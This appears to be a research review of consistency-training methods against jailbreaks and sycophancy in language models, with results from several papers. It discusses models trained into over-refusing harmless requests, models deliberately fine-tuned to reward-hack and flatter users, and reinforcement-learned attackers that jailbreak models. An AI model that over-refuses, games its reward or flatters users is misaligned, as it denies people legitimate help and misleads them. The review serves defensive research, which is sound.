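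BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. This is far from complete collapse. The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, and a separate model judged only whether the trained model refused, not whether its answers were good.

The refusals probably come more from the training data than from consistency. When Irpan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Gemma 3 27B on refusals written by an older model, it answered only 69.9% of the WildJailbreak requests, fewer than after BCT. They left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into such training, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem.

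The models mostly kept their general ability. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% on MMLU and Gemini scored 85.4%. The untrained models scored 81.4% and 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, so Gemini may have lost about five points. Training against sycophancy did less harm. With either method, it raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer from 67.8% to about 80%, and MMLU accuracy rose slightly.

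Irpan and colleagues also compared some replies by hand. Gemini's refusals were more direct after BCT, while after ACT they included more explanation and sometimes stayed in character without giving useful help. They suggest that training on specific tokens makes replies less varied. That would be a mild move towards a stock reply, but they didn't measure the replies' entropy.

Gautam and colleagues found much weaker effects on jailbreaks. Averaged over five models, the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training, 36% after BCT, 37% after MLP matching and 27% after attention matching. (They list 36% for ACT in one table but say in another that they didn't test ACT on jailbreaks.) Attention matching cut the rate from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B.

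In earlier work by Irpan and colleagues, BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7% for Gemma 3 4B. Gautam and colleagues found that it rose from 51% to 61% after BCT on the same model. They used small adapters and only 175 usable base prompts for this model, so weaker training may explain some of the difference.

Gautam and colleagues did not test whether their jailbreak-trained models refused harmless requests. They tested general ability with arithmetic, common-sense and factual questions, and the average score never fell by more than about 1.3 points. For the two Gemma models, however, the scores are identical to three decimals for all four methods and for both jailbreak and sycophancy training. This is surprising because the adapters changed jailbreak success so much, and one possible explanation is that the test ran without them.

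### The clearest case of lost ability

Han and colleagues compared BCT with on-policy training on three models. Both methods cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to 4% or less. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. These adaptive attacks succeeded 97% of the time on average against the undefended models and about 1% of the time or less against the models with on-policy training.

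The figures for BCT under adaptive attack are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, the introduction says the attacker broke 87% of cases, and the results section gives an average success rate of 5%. The 5% figure fits best with the per-model results, which are 12% for Qwen3-4B, 4% for Qwen3-8B and roughly the same rate as with on-policy training for gpt-oss-20b.

That last model is an open-weight model from OpenAI. After jailbreak training with BCT, its accuracy fell below 10% on all three tests of general ability: science questions, mathematics and following instructions. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, so a model that always chose "A" would score about 25%. A score below 10% means that the model often gave no valid answer. The BCT-trained model also refused many more harmless requests than the model with on-policy training.

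These results are consistent with a collapse into refusals. The training set had only 100 dangerous requests, every target was a refusal, and the model trained on the data nine times. But a formatting fault could produce similar scores. In the sycophancy experiments, some stored replies for gpt-oss-20b lacked the reasoning section that the model normally writes. Han and colleagues report that training on these examples taught the model to skip reasoning and made it collapse. After they removed the faulty examples, BCT still lowered the model's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, compared with about 7 for on-policy training.

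The on-policy method preserved much more of the model's ability than BCT did after jailbreak training, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the replies came from. For gpt-oss-20b, BCT also used a learning rate ten times higher and nearly twice as many passes through the data. On-policy training can also cause over-refusal. When Han and colleagues used it to teach Llama 3.1 8B to mention safety risks, the model's score on harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

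The sycophancy results showed no sign of collapse. On-policy training lowered the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Accuracy rose on wrapped questions and hardly changed on plain ones.

### Did anyone measure the representations?

None of these three papers measured whether the representations of different prompts became more alike. They don't report the representations' variance across prompts, their effective rank, or how well a linear classifier can recover a request's topic from the trained model's activations.

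Irpan and colleagues came closest to testing for collapse when they tracked the ACT loss while training with BCT. The loss rose, so BCT didn't work by bringing the activations for wrapped prompts closer to the frozen targets. But either harmless drift or collapse could explain the rise, since both move activations away from those targets. The loss fell during ACT training, which is more reassuring, but to rule out collapse we would need to compare it with the variance of the targets.

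Gautam and colleagues studied how training shifts activations on average. They found that ACT, MLP matching and attention matching shifted them in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. The average shift doesn't measure how spread out the activations are after training. It can be the same whether every activation moves by the same vector, which preserves all distinctions between them, or they all move to one point, which removes those distinctions.

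Their experiment with personas offers some indirect evidence. They gave a model up to 32 biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure, which can lead it to adopt that figure's identity and values. A judge then scored its answers to ethical questions from 0 to 100. With 32 facts, the untrained model averaged 11 for harmful figures and 90 for harmless ones. After MLP matching, all 24 harmful figures scored 100 and all 20 harmless figures scored exactly 60.

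Such uniform scores suggest stock replies. In an online summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say the model also lost its ability to engage constructively with biographical facts, even about harmless people. But it still responded differently to the two groups, so it hadn't collapsed completely. With BCT, the score was 100 for all 44 figures, which is even more uniform but also the best possible result. The persona should make no difference here, so ignoring it is a failure only if the model also ignores biographical facts when a user asks about them.

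### Agreement on bad behaviour

A model can also become consistently bad without losing information. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55 percentage points, and BCT reduced it by 49. But sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and by 10 with BCT. The BCT increase varied a lot between runs.

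This seems to contradict the drop in sycophancy that Irpan and colleagues found, but the starting models differ. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain prompts well, so the targets were good. Africa and Mani started from models that were already systematically sycophantic and often showed the same fault in their replies to plain prompts. A frozen target prevents collapse by preserving the initial model's behaviour, including any bad behaviour.

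A model with entrenched sycophancy can be the opposite of a collapsed one. Suppose users suggest each of four answers equally often, and the model always repeats the suggestion. Its reply then carries ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information about the prompt, the maximum for four options, so a mutual-information term would reward this model.

The two failures can also overlap. In Africa and Mani's test of sycophancy, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. A model that always agrees gives the same verdict every time, so its verdict carries no information. If half of the proposals are right, a verdict that is always correct carries 0.69 nats, and so does one that is always wrong. Raising the mutual information could stop the model from always agreeing, but it wouldn't teach the model arithmetic.

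The models in this study also did not drift towards refusing everything. StrongREJECT scores how much a model helps with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. After consistency training, the score rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113.

### Mutual information between prompts and replies

Some methods for language models do include a mutual-information term. ENIGMA, which trains models to follow written principles, applies InfoNCE to pairs of principles and responses. This rewards the model when the principle can be identified from the response. The term penalises giving the same response to every principle, because the bound on mutual information would then fall to zero, as it does for a constant image representation.

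The mutual information objective does not penalise a model for giving one stock reply per principle. If eight principles are equally common and each has its own fixed reply, the replies carry ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats of information about the principle, which is the maximum, even if the model ignores the user's question. Other parts of the training have to make the replies useful.

UpSkill shows that this can happen in practice. It rewards a model for giving distinguishable replies to different codes in the prompt, with the aim of producing varied solutions to a problem. In some runs, the model raised the mutual information by producing distinct kinds of gibberish, which avoided a constant output but gave useless replies.

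Neither term compares a plain prompt with its wrapped copy, so neither measures robustness to jailbreaks. A term closer to those used in the image methods would apply InfoNCE to the replies to those two prompts. It would penalise a stock refusal, because nobody could tell from it which request the model had received. But a jailbroken model that explains how to make a particular drug also reveals the request. If it gave the same explanation for the plain prompt, both the mutual information and the consistency would be high, and the model would still be unsafe.
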